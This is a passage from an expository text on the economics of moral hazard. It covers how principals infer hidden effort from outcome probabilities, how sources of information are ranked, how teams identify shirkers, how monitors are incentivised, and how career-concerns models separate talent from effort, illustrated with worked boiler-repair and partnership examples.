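Suppose the manager also records when in the winter a boiler fails. The part test that costs 3 catches the faults that cause trouble early in the winter but misses many of the slower ones.

| | Fails before Christmas | Fails after Christmas | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No test** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Part test** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Full test** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

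The chance that a repair holds is the same as before. But with the coin toss, the chance of an early failure is now 0.35, of a late failure 0.15 and of a repair that holds 0.5. These chances no longer match those of the part test, because the technician leaves half of his boilers untested and many of those fail early. If the manager pays nothing for an early failure, 6 units for a late one and 8 for a repair that holds, the technician gets 3.4 units from the part test, 3.0 from the full test and 2.8 from no test.

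If an action's row isn't a mixture of the other rows, some contract can induce that action, no matter how much the agent dislikes it. Hermalin and Katz call this requirement the convex-hull condition. Sekiguchi points out that an action meets this condition if it makes some outcome more likely than every other action does. That is why the manager could always induce the full test, even with two outcomes.

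A third outcome helps only if it gives information about the action that the other two don't. Recording whether a boiler failed on a weekday or at the weekend would also give her three columns, but the two kinds of failure would stay in the same proportion under every action, so the coin toss would still be a perfect imitation.

The condition also doesn't depend on how large the difference is. Suppose a part test shifts the odds only slightly from those of the coin toss, to 0.34, 0.16 and 0.5. The part test costs 1 unit more than the coin toss, and its only effect is to raise the chance of a late rather than an early failure by 0.01. The manager therefore has to pay at least 100 units more for a late failure than for an early one. She also has to pay more for a late failure than for a repair that holds, since otherwise the technician would do the full test. The part test is implementable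 in theory, but no sensible manager would offer a contract that pays the technician most for a late failure.

*Individual full rank* is a stronger condition, which covers all of an agent's actions at once. It holds when the rows of the matrix are linearly independent, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others even if some of the weights are negative. It is one of the conditions that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) to show how patient players can sustain cooperation when they see only noisy signals of one another's behaviour. (They needed another condition to tell one player's deviations from another's, which matters for teams.)

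Full rank requires at least as many outcomes as actions, because a matrix can't have more independent rows than columns. With two outcomes, each row is determined by a single number, the chance of success, and among any three such numbers the middle one is always a mixture of the outer two. The table with three outcomes has full rank, so the manager can choose the utility that each of the three actions gives the technician and solve three equations for the three payments that produce it. She can therefore induce any of the actions, however much he dislikes it.

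She can also use the same equations to infer his actions from the outcomes. If, over a very long record, 35% of his boilers fail early, 15% fail late and 50% hold, he must be skipping the tests half the time and doing full tests the other half. If the figures are 10%, 40% and 50%, he is doing part tests every time. So if the matrix has full rank and she knows it, she can work out how often he takes each action without knowing anything about his costs.

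The condition is sufficient for inducing an action but not necessary. For example, the part test that cost 1 was implementable with only two outcomes. When effort can vary continuously, there are infinitely many actions, and no finite list of outcomes can give full rank. These models usually assume instead that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so the agent saves nothing by mixing high and low effort.

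### Which source of information is better

A manager choosing between two sources of information can compare what each lets her induce the agent to do and how much she must pay to induce it. The informativeness principle ranks the two sources only when one consists of the other plus an extra signal.

David Blackwell's comparison of experiments, from the early 1950s, is more general. One source of information is better than another if someone could produce the second by scrambling or merging the results of the first. For example, a record of when each boiler failed is better than a record of which boilers failed, because removing the dates from the first produces the second. Everyone prefers the better source, whatever decision they face. But most pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, because neither can be produced from the other.

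Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a test for incentive problems, based on likelihood ratios, that ranks more pairs of information sources than Blackwell's or Holmström's. Suppose a technician's diligence raises the chance that a repair holds from 0.6 to 0.9, and the chance of a good review from the tenant from 0.49 to 0.51. A repair that holds is 0.67 times as likely from an idle technician as from a diligent one, and a failed repair is 4 times as likely. For good and bad reviews, the ratios are 0.96 and 1.04. Both pairs of ratios average 1 when the technician is diligent, but the ratios for repairs are more spread out. Kim showed that a source whose ratios have the same average as another's but a wider spread (a *mean-preserving spread*) is at least as good for the principal.

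Kim's argument depends on the first-order approach, which checks only small changes in effort and can miss a large one. Chen (2025), in *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order*, removes that dependence by using a different comparison of spread. This comparison is weaker than Blackwell's, so it can rank pairs of sources that Blackwell's cannot, and it still identifies which source makes it cheaper to give incentives to any risk-averse agent.

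*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia 2025) explains these rankings geometrically. In its model, each row of the matrix stands for an underlying result that the agent can produce, and the principal sees only a noisy signal of that result. A contract matters to the agent only through the expected utility it gives him in each row, so the paper compares sources by the lists of expected utilities they make possible. If E is the matrix and v is the list of utilities that the contract attaches to the signals, the list of expected utilities is Ev. The rankings differ in which v they allow.

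| Ranking | Utilities from pay that it allows | What the better source guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| **Column space** | Any, including heavy fines | The principal can induce everything she could with the other source |
| **Conic span** | Never below zero | It costs no more, if the agent is risk-neutral and she can't fine him |
| **Zonotope** | Between zero and a cap | It costs no more, even if the agent is risk-averse |
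| **Blackwell** | Not limited to pay | It is at least as good for any decision |

Each ranking in the table is stricter than the one above it, although the last two agree when the matrix of outcome probabilities has only two rows. The zonotope ranking is the same as Chen's. Blackwell's is stricter because it covers choices among any set of options, while a principal writing a contract chooses only how much to pay.

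The column-space ranking is the test of implementability. Xia proves that one source ranks at least as high as another exactly when, for every cost function and every attitude to risk, the principal can induce with the first everything she can induce with the second. The ranking doesn't measure how much she must pay. Repairs and tenants' reviews are tied on it because in both cases the two rows differ, so she can give them any utilities she likes. If diligence costs a risk-neutral technician £30 and she can't fine him, she needs a bonus of £100 for a repair that holds, which costs her £90 on average. To get the same diligence through reviews, she needs a bonus of £1,500, which costs her £765 on average. Outcomes may therefore carry a trace of effort that is too expensive to act on. If she could also charge him a fee for taking the job, she could recover the excess and the two sources would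 cost her the same.

Less detailed information can also help. In *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) study what a planner could achieve by choosing what the principal sees. Their construction uses two signals. The desired action and all costlier ones always give the good signal, while cheaper actions give it only some of the time. Suppose an inspection always passes a boiler after a part test or a full test, and passes 20% of boilers that had no test. The part test costs the technician 3 units and the full test costs 4. With a bonus of 4 units for passing, he now nets 1 unit from the part test, 0.8 on average from no test and nothing from the full test. Because the inspection doesn't distinguish between the two tests, he has no reason to do the costlier one. In Xia's terms, the record of failures with dates contains both the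 inspection and the plain record of failures, but neither of those contains the other.

### Measures that add up different kinds of work

In all of these examples noise stands between effort and outcome, so it is tempting to think that precise measurement would solve the problem. Holmström gives a case with no noise at all. The agent has two activities, e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, and the principal observes

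x = e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>,

but only e<sub>1</sub> is worth anything to her. The other activity is manipulation, which raises the measure and produces nothing. She learns the sum exactly and never learns the split, because every combination with the same total gives the same row.

Suppose a salesman can make e<sub>1</sub> units of real sales at a cost to himself of e<sub>1</sub>²/2, and fake e<sub>2</sub> units at a cost of e<sub>2</sub>², because he dislikes faking. If he earns α for each unit of measured sales, he sets e<sub>1</sub> = α and e<sub>2</sub> = α/2. With α = 1, he makes 1 unit of real sales and 0.5 of fake ones. The real sales are worth 1 to his employer, who has to compensate him for effort costing 0.75, leaving a gain of 0.25. With α = 2/3, measured sales drop from 1.5 to 1, but the employer's gain rises to 0.33. Holmström's general point is that lowering α slightly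 below 1 always increases the gain here, because the employer loses only honest work that was barely worth its cost and no longer has to compensate the salesman for some of the faking, which was worth nothing.

The employer in this example can work out that a third of measured sales are fake only because she knows something about the agent's costs. If she knows his cost of honest selling, she can deduce that he makes 1 unit of real sales when α = 1, so the other 0.5 must be fake. Knowing his cost of faking would also be enough. If she knows neither, measured sales of 1.5 could be entirely real or entirely fake.

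Holmström's main illustration is the Wells Fargo scandal. The bank had come through the financial crisis with a good reputation, and its branch managers had strong incentives to sell extra products to existing customers. As the targets tightened and performance was measured daily, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. Each of these shell accounts added as much to the sales count as a real one, but together they added only about $2.6 million to profit, and they cost customers an estimated $2.50 per account. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees were dismissed or resigned, and the chief executive resigned. Holmström thinks the damage to the bank's reputation cost it far more than the penalties.

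The sales count didn't distinguish fake accounts from real ones, but account activity would have, because customers didn't use the fake ones. The date of failure distinguished the part test from the coin toss in the same way. If bonuses had also depended on account activity, though, it might not have remained a reliable check for long, since branch managers could presumably have moved some money through the fake accounts. Similarly, in Atlanta, teachers under pressure to raise test scores corrected their pupils' answers. A single set of good results can't distinguish teaching from cheating, but the scores rose and fell by extraordinary amounts from one year to the next, and the investigation that followed found cheating in 44 of 56 schools.

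Manipulation isn't required for a good measure to do harm. Suppose that a salesman divides his time between making sales, which his employer can count exactly, and looking after the firm's reputation, which she can judge only from scattered complaints. An hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other. Paying more per sale then pulls him away from customers' long-term interests. She can respond by paying for reputation, however badly she measures it, or by paying less per sale so that reputation costs him less to look after. If she has no measure of reputation, and can't do without it, Holmström's model says that she should pay for neither. The salesman's sales reveal his selling effort perfectly, and the best contract ignores them. (This works if he is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed salary, as most employees are.)

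### Agents who can choose any distribution

In the manager's matrix, the technician picks from a short list of rows. In *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (2024), Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes let the agent choose any probability distribution over a given range of outputs. He can make one output slightly more likely and another slightly less likely without changing the probabilities of the rest. They assume that his costs vary smoothly with the distribution he chooses, and that a distribution never costs less than one it stochastically dominates.

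Take a technician who can choose any success probability p at a cost of 5p². With a bonus of b he maximises bp − 5p², so he chooses p = b/10. The manager can get a success rate of 0.5 with a bonus of 5, or 0.8 with a bonus of 8. In each case the bonus equals the marginal cost of raising p. Georgiadis and colleagues prove the general version, that some contract induces every distribution μ. It pays the agent w(x) for output x so that

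u(w(x)) = c<sub>μ</sub>(x) + m

for every output that μ can produce. Here c<sub>μ</sub>(x) is the marginal cost of putting a little more probability on x, and m is a constant that depends on the lowest wage allowed.

This formula contains no likelihood ratio. With only two outcomes, the difference from the standard model is hard to notice, because the cost of effort fixes the bonus there too. With more outcomes, many contracts would make the standard agent diligent, because slacking off changes all the probabilities at once in a fixed pattern. The principal can therefore choose a contract that puts the rewards and penalties on the outcomes that are the best evidence of diligence. A flexible agent can shift probability between any two outcomes without changing the rest, so the contract must meet a separate condition for each outcome. Those conditions fix the whole contract apart from the constant,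 so the principal cannot also adjust the pay for each outcome to reflect how strongly it indicates diligence.

Pay therefore never falls as output rises, at least among outputs that the agent actually produces. In the earlier example of slumps and booms, the best contract paid a salesman more for selling 2 units than for selling 9. A flexible salesman would arrange to sell 2 whenever he would otherwise have sold 9, because selling 2 is easier and pays better. Georgiadis and colleagues get this result without assuming a monotone likelihood ratio.

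Their result depends on the agent's flexibility, and they say that agents in practice may have little. A technician, for example, usually can't remove one kind of breakdown without affecting the others. Most of their results hold if the agent can adjust the output distribution slightly in any direction, but that still excludes most versions of Holmström's 1979 model, where effort shifts the whole distribution together. The principal also has to see output itself. In Xia's model, the agent is just as flexible, but the principal sees only a signal of output. If that signal is pure noise, she can induce only the agent's least costly option.

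The flexible agent's principal learns almost nothing from a single output, only that he chose a distribution in which that output was possible. But if he makes the same choice on every job and chance affects each job independently, she can learn the distribution he chose from the long-run frequencies of outputs. The distribution is his action in this model, so she can identify his action completely without knowing his costs. If she also knows how he values money, she can use the pay schedule to work out his marginal cost of producing one output instead of another.

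The manager can't recover how the technician produced the distribution. Georgiadis and colleagues define the cost of a distribution as the cost of the cheapest way to produce it, including by randomising. For the technician with three kinds of test, the cheapest way to reach a success rate of 0.5 is the coin toss, which costs 2, so the part test, which costs 3, drops out of the model. The manager can get him to choose that success rate, but not the part test. With a bonus of 6.67, he is indifferent between all success rates from 0.2 to 0.8, because each extra percentage point adds as much to his cost as to his expected bonus. She therefore can't predict his success rate from the contract and his costs, and has to look at how many of his repairs hold.

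## Working out which member of a team shirked

When several people produce one result, a bad result can prove that somebody shirked without showing who. Suppose a fitter, who installs boilers, and a plumber, who lays pipes, go into partnership. Proper work costs each of them the equivalent of £28 a job. At first there is no noise, so each partner who works adds exactly £50 to the value of the job. Both should therefore work, making the job worth £100.

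If the fitter and the plumber split the proceeds equally, a partner who shirks saves £28 and loses only £25. No other split solves the problem, because a job worth £50 proves that one of them shirked but doesn't reveal which. To deter both, the contract must cut each partner's pay by at least £28 when the job is worth £50. Those cuts total at least £56, but shirking reduces the proceeds by only £50.

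Holmström showed in 1982 that this shortage always arises when partners choose effort on a continuous scale and share everything they produce. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs a partner what it adds to output. If output falls slightly, each partner's pay must therefore fall by about as much, or someone would gain by causing the drop. With n partners, total pay must fall n times as fast as output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, warns that the quick calculus proof covers only smooth sharing rules, and gives a longer one that also covers rules with sudden jumps.

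Holmström's remedy lets some of the money leave the partnership. Each partner gets £50 if the job is worth £100 and nothing otherwise, and an outsider keeps whatever is left. Legros (1989), in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, notes that a charity could play this role, but doubts that partners would hand the money over, since real partnerships generally share all their profit. The outsider also gains £50 when one partner shirks, while the shirker loses only £22, so both would be better off if the outsider bribed a partner to shirk. Legros also considers having partners post bonds that they would forfeit for shirking, but nobody would know whose bond to take.

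### Success or failure

In a noisy version of the example, a job succeeds with probability 0.9 if both partners work, 0.5 if one shirks and 0.1 if both do. A success is worth £100 and a failure nothing. A failure is five times as likely when one partner shirks as when both work, so it is good evidence of shirking, but it is equally strong evidence against each partner.

Working raises the chance of success by 0.4, so each partner needs to earn at least £28/0.4 = £70 more from a success than from a failure. Together they need £140, but a success brings in only £100. *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships* (Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi, 2008) shows that the best one-off arrangement is then to give one partner all the proceeds and let the other rest. That yields £22 a job after the cost of effort, compared with £34 if both worked.

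Partners who work together for years can do better, because they can punish a failure by cooperating less in future. In this example they can raise the average to at most £30, however patient they are. With equal shares, a partner who shirks saves £28 and gives up £20, a gain of £8. Kobayashi and colleagues' formula divides this gain by the likelihood ratio of a failure minus one, which gives a loss of 8/(5 − 1) = £2 per partner on every job.

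The loss comes from punishing partners who haven't shirked. If the partners value each job's earnings 10% less than the previous job's, they can reach £30 by working until a job fails, then tossing a weighted coin that gives a 22% chance of stopping for good. One job in ten fails even when both work, so they will eventually stop even though neither has shirked. More patient partners can stop less often, but they lose more when they stop, and the two effects cancel out.

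Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, discovered this lasting inefficiency. In their example, the probability of success is the sum of the two partners' efforts, up to a maximum of 1. A success is worth 1 to each partner, and an effort of a costs the partner who makes it qa². With q = 2.8, each partner gets 0.27 per period if they play only once, and would get 0.36 if both chose the efficient effort. If they discount the future at all, their average payoff can't exceed 0.30, however patient they are. If they don't discount it, they can reach efficiency.

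In the partners' best equilibrium, each works harder than is efficient, at an effort of 0.5, which makes success certain. The first failure then proves that somebody shirked, and both go back to low effort for good. They need the extra effort to avoid punishing each other when neither has shirked.

When two partners are equally suspected of shirking, both have to lose after a bad result, and nobody receives what they lose. Radner and colleagues explain that a principal and a single agent don't have this problem. The principal can gain whatever the agent loses, so the two can get close to efficiency if they are patient.

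### Outcomes that point to one partner

Suppose that on another kind of job, also worth £100 if it succeeds, the partners can see what went wrong.

| | Boiler fault | Pipe fault | System works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Fitter shirks** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Plumber shirks** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the partners recorded only success or failure, they again couldn't tell who had shirked, because shirking by either one lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5. But a boiler fault is four times as likely if the fitter shirked, and no more likely than usual if the plumber did. So they split the money from each success equally, but the fitter pays the plumber £50 after a boiler fault, and the plumber pays the fitter £50 after a pipe fault. A fitter who shirks saves £28, but he loses an average of £15 from his share of successes and another £15 in extra payments.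 Both partners now work, and no money leaves the partnership. A fitter who works still pays the plumber on one job in ten, but he receives a payment just as often.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's 1994 paper on the folk theorem turned this difference into a condition on matrices, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, restate. Fix a plan that says what everyone should do. For partner i, let Π<sub>i</sub> be the matrix of his actions and their outcome probabilities when the others follow the plan. Do the same for partner j, and stack the two matrices to form Π<sub>ij</sub>. The plan is *pairwise identifiable* for i and j if

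rank Π<sub>ij</sub> = rank Π<sub>i</sub> + rank Π<sub>j</sub> − 1.

The 1 comes off because both matrices contain the distribution that results when everyone follows the plan. If the rank is any lower, some change that i can make to the outcome probabilities is also one that j can make. The plan has *pairwise full rank* if

rank Π<sub>ij</sub> = |A<sub>i</sub>| + |A<sub>j</sub>| − 1,

where |A<sub>i</sub>| is the number of actions open to i. This is a stronger requirement, because it combines pairwise identifiability with individual full rank for both partners.

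In the success-or-failure example, the fitter's matrix and the plumber's matrix both have rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Each matrix has rank 2, and so does the stack of the two, which needs rank 3. Two outcomes are never enough, because the stack then has only two columns and its rank can't exceed 2. With the three outcomes in the table, the stack has rank 3, so the plan in which both people work meets both conditions.

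A *folk theorem* states that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of payoffs that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could force on him. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's version for noisy outcomes requires that each pair of players has some plan with pairwise full rank, that every plan without randomising has individual full rank, and that the possible payoffs vary enough. If every plan without randomising is pairwise identifiable, a weaker version holds for payoffs that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the one-off game. The players don't need to pay each other. After a boiler fault, for example, the plumber might rest on some later jobs while the fitter works.

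Larger teams can meet a weaker condition. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that if a plan is efficient, and pairwise identifiable for just one pair in the team, some scheme of payments between members will sustain it. Suppose the fitter and plumber, on their success-or-failure jobs, join up with another pair who do the same work at separate addresses. When one pair's job fails, each of them pays £20 to the other pair. Each partner now has £70 at stake, £50 from his share of a success and £20 from the fine, which is what he needed. Nobody finds out who in a pair shirked, but the other pair can't have caused the failure, so giving them the fines doesn't reward the shirker. In *Mediated Partnerships*, Rahman and Obara (2010) state the general requirement that, for any profitable deviation, there must be some group behaviour under which the outcomes statistically identify someone as innocent.

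These rank conditions refer only to probabilities, so they guarantee success whatever effort costs. *Efficiency in partnerships* (Legros and Matsushima, 1991) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which also depends on costs. In one version, a sharing rule can sustain efficient effort unless each partner has a deviation, possibly random, such that all the deviations change the outcome probabilities in the same way and the partners' gains from them add up to more than zero. In the success-or-failure example, the two ways of shirking have the same effect on those probabilities. The partners' gains total £56 of saved effort minus £40 of lost output, or £16, so the condition fails. If a success were worth £140 or more, the total gain would not be positive, and both partners would work even though nobody could tell which of them had shirked if one did.

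Their other version measures how tempting deviations are relative to how well the outcomes separate them. Let a* be the efficient plan, and let α<sub>i</sub> be a deviation by partner i alone. Then define

β(α) = Σ<sub>i</sub>[U<sub>i</sub>(α<sub>i</sub>, a*<sub>−i</sub>) − U<sub>i</sub>(a*)] / (n[1 − Σ<sub>x</sub> min<sub>i</sub> p(x|α<sub>i</sub>, a*<sub>−i</sub>)]).

The numerator is the sum of the partners' gains. The bracket in the denominator approaches zero as their deviations produce increasingly similar distributions of outcomes. Efficient effort is sustainable exactly when β has an upper limit. If the only outcomes are success and failure, β has no upper limit, because the fitter and plumber can shirk at almost equal rates and bring the denominator as close to zero as they like. With the three outcomes in the table, β never exceeds about 43. In this example, that is also the smallest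 payment in pounds that makes both partners work.

Partners who fail the test can still come close to efficiency if one of them behaves unpredictably. Legros showed that some way of sharing output leads each partner to take the efficient action almost all the time. In the jobs without noise, suppose the fitter secretly rests on one job in a hundred, chosen at random. The fitter's absence alone leaves that job worth £50, so if it is worth nothing, the plumber must have shirked too. The partners can set the fitter's pay £28 lower for a £50 job than for a £100 job, so that he doesn't mind whether he works or rests. The plumber then loses the other £22, which isn't quite enough to make him work, but a further loss of £622 when a job is worth nothing makes up the difference. The fitter's rests cost the partnership an average of 22p a job. However, the plumber has to be able to pay the fine, which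 grows as the rests become rarer.

### Giving a monitor a reason to monitor

A team could instead hire a monitor, but the monitor might shirk too. Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check the till against the bills each night. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. So she secretly takes money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob for reporting a mismatch on those nights and for reporting none on the others, so he has to count to know what to report.

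Rahman's full version has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday 1 unit and monitoring costs Robinson 1 unit. Robinson sees what Friday does only if he monitors, and nobody else sees it at all. With one choice of probabilities, the contract runs as follows:

1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work (90% of the time) or to shirk (10%).
2. Separately, she tells Robinson to monitor (10% of the time) or to rest (90%).
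3. If she told Robinson to monitor, he reports whether Friday worked. Otherwise she pays neither of them.
4. If she told Friday to work and Robinson reports that he did, she pays Friday 10 units and Robinson 1.11.
5. If she told Friday to shirk and Robinson reports that he did, she pays Robinson 10 units and Friday nothing.
6. If the report doesn't match her instruction to Friday, she pays neither of them.

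If Robinson monitors, he always gives the matching report and earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units on average, or 1 after the cost of monitoring. If he rests, he earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 on average by always reporting that Friday worked, or 0.1 × 10 = 1 by always reporting that Friday shirked. All three options leave him with 1 unit on average, so slightly higher pay makes monitoring strictly better. Friday has a 10% chance of earning 10 units by working, which just covers his effort.

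The owner can test Robinson because she sometimes secretly tells Friday to shirk, and then knows that Robinson should report shirking. Without the secret instruction, a report that Friday had worked could mean that he did, or that Robinson hadn't looked. The owner can't stop giving the instruction entirely. If Friday always worked, Robinson would know the right report without looking, so he would never monitor, and then Friday would shirk. But she can make both the monitoring and the deliberate shirking as rare as she likes by making the payments large enough. Rahman calls an arrangement that she can approach in this way *virtually enforceable*.

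Rahman proves that the principal can virtually enforce a plan, whatever people's preferences, if and only if, for each departure from that plan, some behaviour by the others, perhaps only occasional, would reveal it. She doesn't need to be able to detect departures from the monitoring itself. If a monitor skips some of his work in a way that never changes the probabilities of his reports, those reports still reveal the same shirking by the worker.

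Real organisations use similar tests. Rahman's examples include American airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers judging image quality receive some images whose quality is already known. The scheme is vulnerable to collusion, since Friday could tell Robinson what his instructions were and both could then avoid effort. Rahman correctly replies that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but workers who talk to each other may collude anyway. The main theorems also put no limit on payments and let money come from outside the team. *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships* (Obara and Rahman, 2006) extends the approach to partnerships that must balance their budgets, and suggests secretly appointing one of the partners as principal.

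### When partners don't know what a fault means

The fitter and plumber could assign blame because they knew which faults each of them was likely to cause. In *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) study what happens when partners have to learn this from the same outcomes they use to monitor one another.

Suppose the partners don't know whose carelessness causes which fault. Perhaps poor pipework damages boilers and a badly fitted boiler bursts pipes, in which case the bottom two rows of the table should be swapped. As long as both partners work, the outcome probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 whichever table is right, so they can't learn which it is. But if they agree that the fitter will rest for a while and the plumber will work, frequent boiler faults will confirm the original table, and frequent pipe faults will confirm the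 one with the rows swapped. Fudenberg and Yamamoto analyse a partnership with this structure and show that patient partners can get as close to efficiency as they like.

Their simplest general condition is *statewise full rank*. Stack partner i's matrix under one theory of how outcomes arise on partner j's matrix under another, and require

rank = |A<sub>i</sub>| + |A<sub>j</sub>|.

This time 1 is not subtracted, because following the plan must lead to different probabilities under the two theories. The outcomes then show which theory is true even if i is deviating under one or j under the other. Two partners with two actions each would need four outcomes, but the fitter and plumber have only three. They succeed under a weaker condition. Roughly, some plan must distinguish the two theories and allow payments that reward a partner under one theory without disturbing anyone's incentives under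 the other.

The partners can fail even this weaker test. Suppose they know who causes which fault but not how good the plumber is. A good plumber's work cuts the chance of a pipe fault from 0.4 to 0.1, as in the table, while a mediocre plumber's work cuts it only to 0.2. When both partners work and the plumber is mediocre, the outcomes have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. A good plumber who works on two thirds of his jobs produces the same probabilities. Fudenberg and Yamamoto call such theories of his skill *entangled*. Any penalty harsh enough to stop a good plumber from slacking also falls on a mediocre one who works every day, and they show that this can keep the partnership short of efficiency however patient the partners are. (This requires the plumber's work to be worth its cost in both cases, so a success has to be worth more than £140.) If the partners knew how good he was, the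 original folk theorem would apply in either case. The negative result covers only strategies that remain optimal whichever theory is true, so partners who act on their beliefs about the plumber's skill might do better.

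## Separating ability from effort

A mediocre plumber who works every day and a good one who rests on a third of his jobs can leave the same record. An observer can infer how much effort a plumber must be making, subtract its effect from his results, and treat the rest as ability. A principal who writes the contracts can also offer several, designed so that agents of different ability choose different ones. Both methods work in theory, but they require knowing how much the agent dislikes effort.

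### Subtracting expected effort

In the *career-concerns* model, which Holmström published in 1982, a worker has no bonus and works hard only to impress future employers. His output in year t is

y<sub>t</sub> = θ + a<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>,

where θ is his talent, a<sub>t</sub> is his effort and ε<sub>t</sub> is noise. Talent and noise follow normal distributions, and the worker knows no more about his own talent than employers do. Each year employers see his output, subtract the effort a\*<sub>t</sub> that they expect of him, and treat the remainder as a noisy measurement of talent. If their starting estimate is m<sub>0</sub>, their estimate after n years is

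m<sub>n</sub> = [h<sub>θ</sub>m<sub>0</sub> + h<sub>ε</sub>Σ(y<sub>t</sub> − a\*<sub>t</sub>)] / (h<sub>θ</sub> + nh<sub>ε</sub>).

Here h<sub>θ</sub> is the precision of the starting estimate (one divided by its variance) and h<sub>ε</sub> is the precision of a single year's output.

Suppose employers initially estimate a worker's talent at 0, the two precisions are equal, and they expect effort of 2. If the worker produces 3, that is 1 more than they expected. They attribute half of the difference to talent and half to luck, so their estimate rises to 0.5. If he averages 3 over ten years, it rises to 10/11, or about 0.91.

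Employers can't see effort, so they have to deduce it from what the worker stands to gain. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, set out a two-period version of the model in which his wage in the second year equals his estimated talent. One more unit of effort raises his output by 1 and the estimate by σ<sub>θ</sub>²/(σ<sub>θ</sub>² + σ<sub>ε</sub>²), where the σ² terms are the variances of talent and noise. He therefore works until

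ψ′(a\*) = δσ<sub>θ</sub>²/(σ<sub>θ</sub>² + σ<sub>ε</sub>²),

where ψ(a) is his cost of effort and δ is the value he puts on next year's pay relative to this year's. With equal variances, δ = 1 and ψ(a) = a²/8, the condition becomes a\*/4 = 1/2, so he chooses effort of 2. He fools nobody, because employers subtract the 2. But if he eased off to 1, they would still subtract 2, and he would lose 0.5 in pay to save 0.375 in effort.

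Now suppose employers are wrong about his costs. Effort actually costs him a²/4, so he chooses 1, but they still subtract 2. If they make the same mistake every year, their estimate after n years is too low by n/(n + 1). This error is 0.5 after one year and 0.96 after 24, and it approaches 1 as the record grows. A longer record also makes employers more confident. After 24 years they would calculate a standard deviation of only 0.2 for their estimate, even though it is 0.96 too low.

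Expected effort also changes from year to year over a long career. The tenth result has a weight of only 1/11 in the estimate, so an established worker has less to gain from impressing people, and employers should subtract less for effort. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's analysis, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

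Employers who know the average talent in a profession can infer average effort from the average output of many workers, so they can't go on misjudging everyone by the same amount. That kind of mistake does no harm if they only want to rank workers. Hidden differences in workers' costs of effort are a harder problem because employers then can't tell a talented worker from a hard-working one, as with the boiler technicians.

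In the model, a log of the worker's hours does not help. Dewatripont and colleagues show that an extra signal doesn't change the worker's incentives if, given his output, it wouldn't change anyone's estimate of his talent. Employers in the model are certain of his effort, so if the log shows short hours, they can only conclude that the log is wrong. Real employers are presumably less certain, and a log that showed short hours year after year would make them reconsider how hard he works.

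### Better information can reduce effort

A principal who writes a contract decides how pay responds to each signal, and she can ignore a signal that doesn't help. Nobody makes that decision in the career-concerns model, because pay simply follows estimated talent. Dewatripont and colleagues show that the worker's incentive is then a covariance,

cov(θ, f<sub>a</sub>/f) = c′(a\*),

where f is the density of whatever employers observe, f<sub>a</sub> is the rate at which it changes with effort, and c′ is the marginal cost of effort. The ratio f<sub>a</sub>/f plays the part of the likelihood ratio when effort is continuous. Effort pays to the extent that the results it makes more likely are also results that employers attribute to talent.

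Better information about talent can therefore weaken the incentive. Suppose the employers of the worker who chose effort of 2 also see an exam result that measures his talent as precisely as a year's output does. They now learn less from his output, so each unit of it moves their estimate of his talent by 1/3 instead of 1/2, and his effort falls to 1.33. If they instead learn enough about his luck to halve the variance of the noise, they also end up knowing more about his talent, but each unit of output moves their estimate by 2/3, and his effort rises to 2.67.

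Some signals give an agent a reason to work less. If employers judge a machine operator by the condition of his machine, and use wears it out, he gains by running it less and appearing to take good care of it.

In one of the paper's examples, a student's exam grade is the sum of talent and effort. Talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, effort is 0 or 1, and working costs the student, say, 0.5. Employers pay a wage equal to the student's expected talent. If they see the grade and expect no effort, working helps only a student with talent 0, whom they will mistake for someone with talent 1. A student who doesn't know his talent therefore expects to gain 1/3 from working, less than the 0.5 it costs him.

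Now suppose the school reports only whether a student's grade was at least 1. If employers expected students to idle, they would pay 3 for a pass and nothing for a fail, so working would raise a student's average pay from 2 to 3. If employers expect students to work, they pay 2 for a pass, and a student who idles has a one in three chance of failing and earning nothing. Working is worth the effort in both cases, so everyone works. But because everyone passes, employers learn nothing about talent. Full grades would have revealed talent exactly, but nobody would have worked.

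This reversal depends on the unusual distribution of talent. When talent and noise both have log-concave densities, as normal variables do, Dewatripont and colleagues find that full grades produce more effort than pass-fail grades.

Talent is harder to infer when effort is more productive for talented people, because the model can then have several equilibria with different levels of effort. Even employers who know the exact cost of effort then can't calculate how much to subtract from the outcome to account for it.

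### Letting firms choose their own contract

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, studied the regulator from the first section, who sees a firm's cost C = β − e but not its intrinsic cost β or the saving e that its manager achieves. Here the firm knows its own type, β, and the regulator can infer it from the contract the firm chooses.

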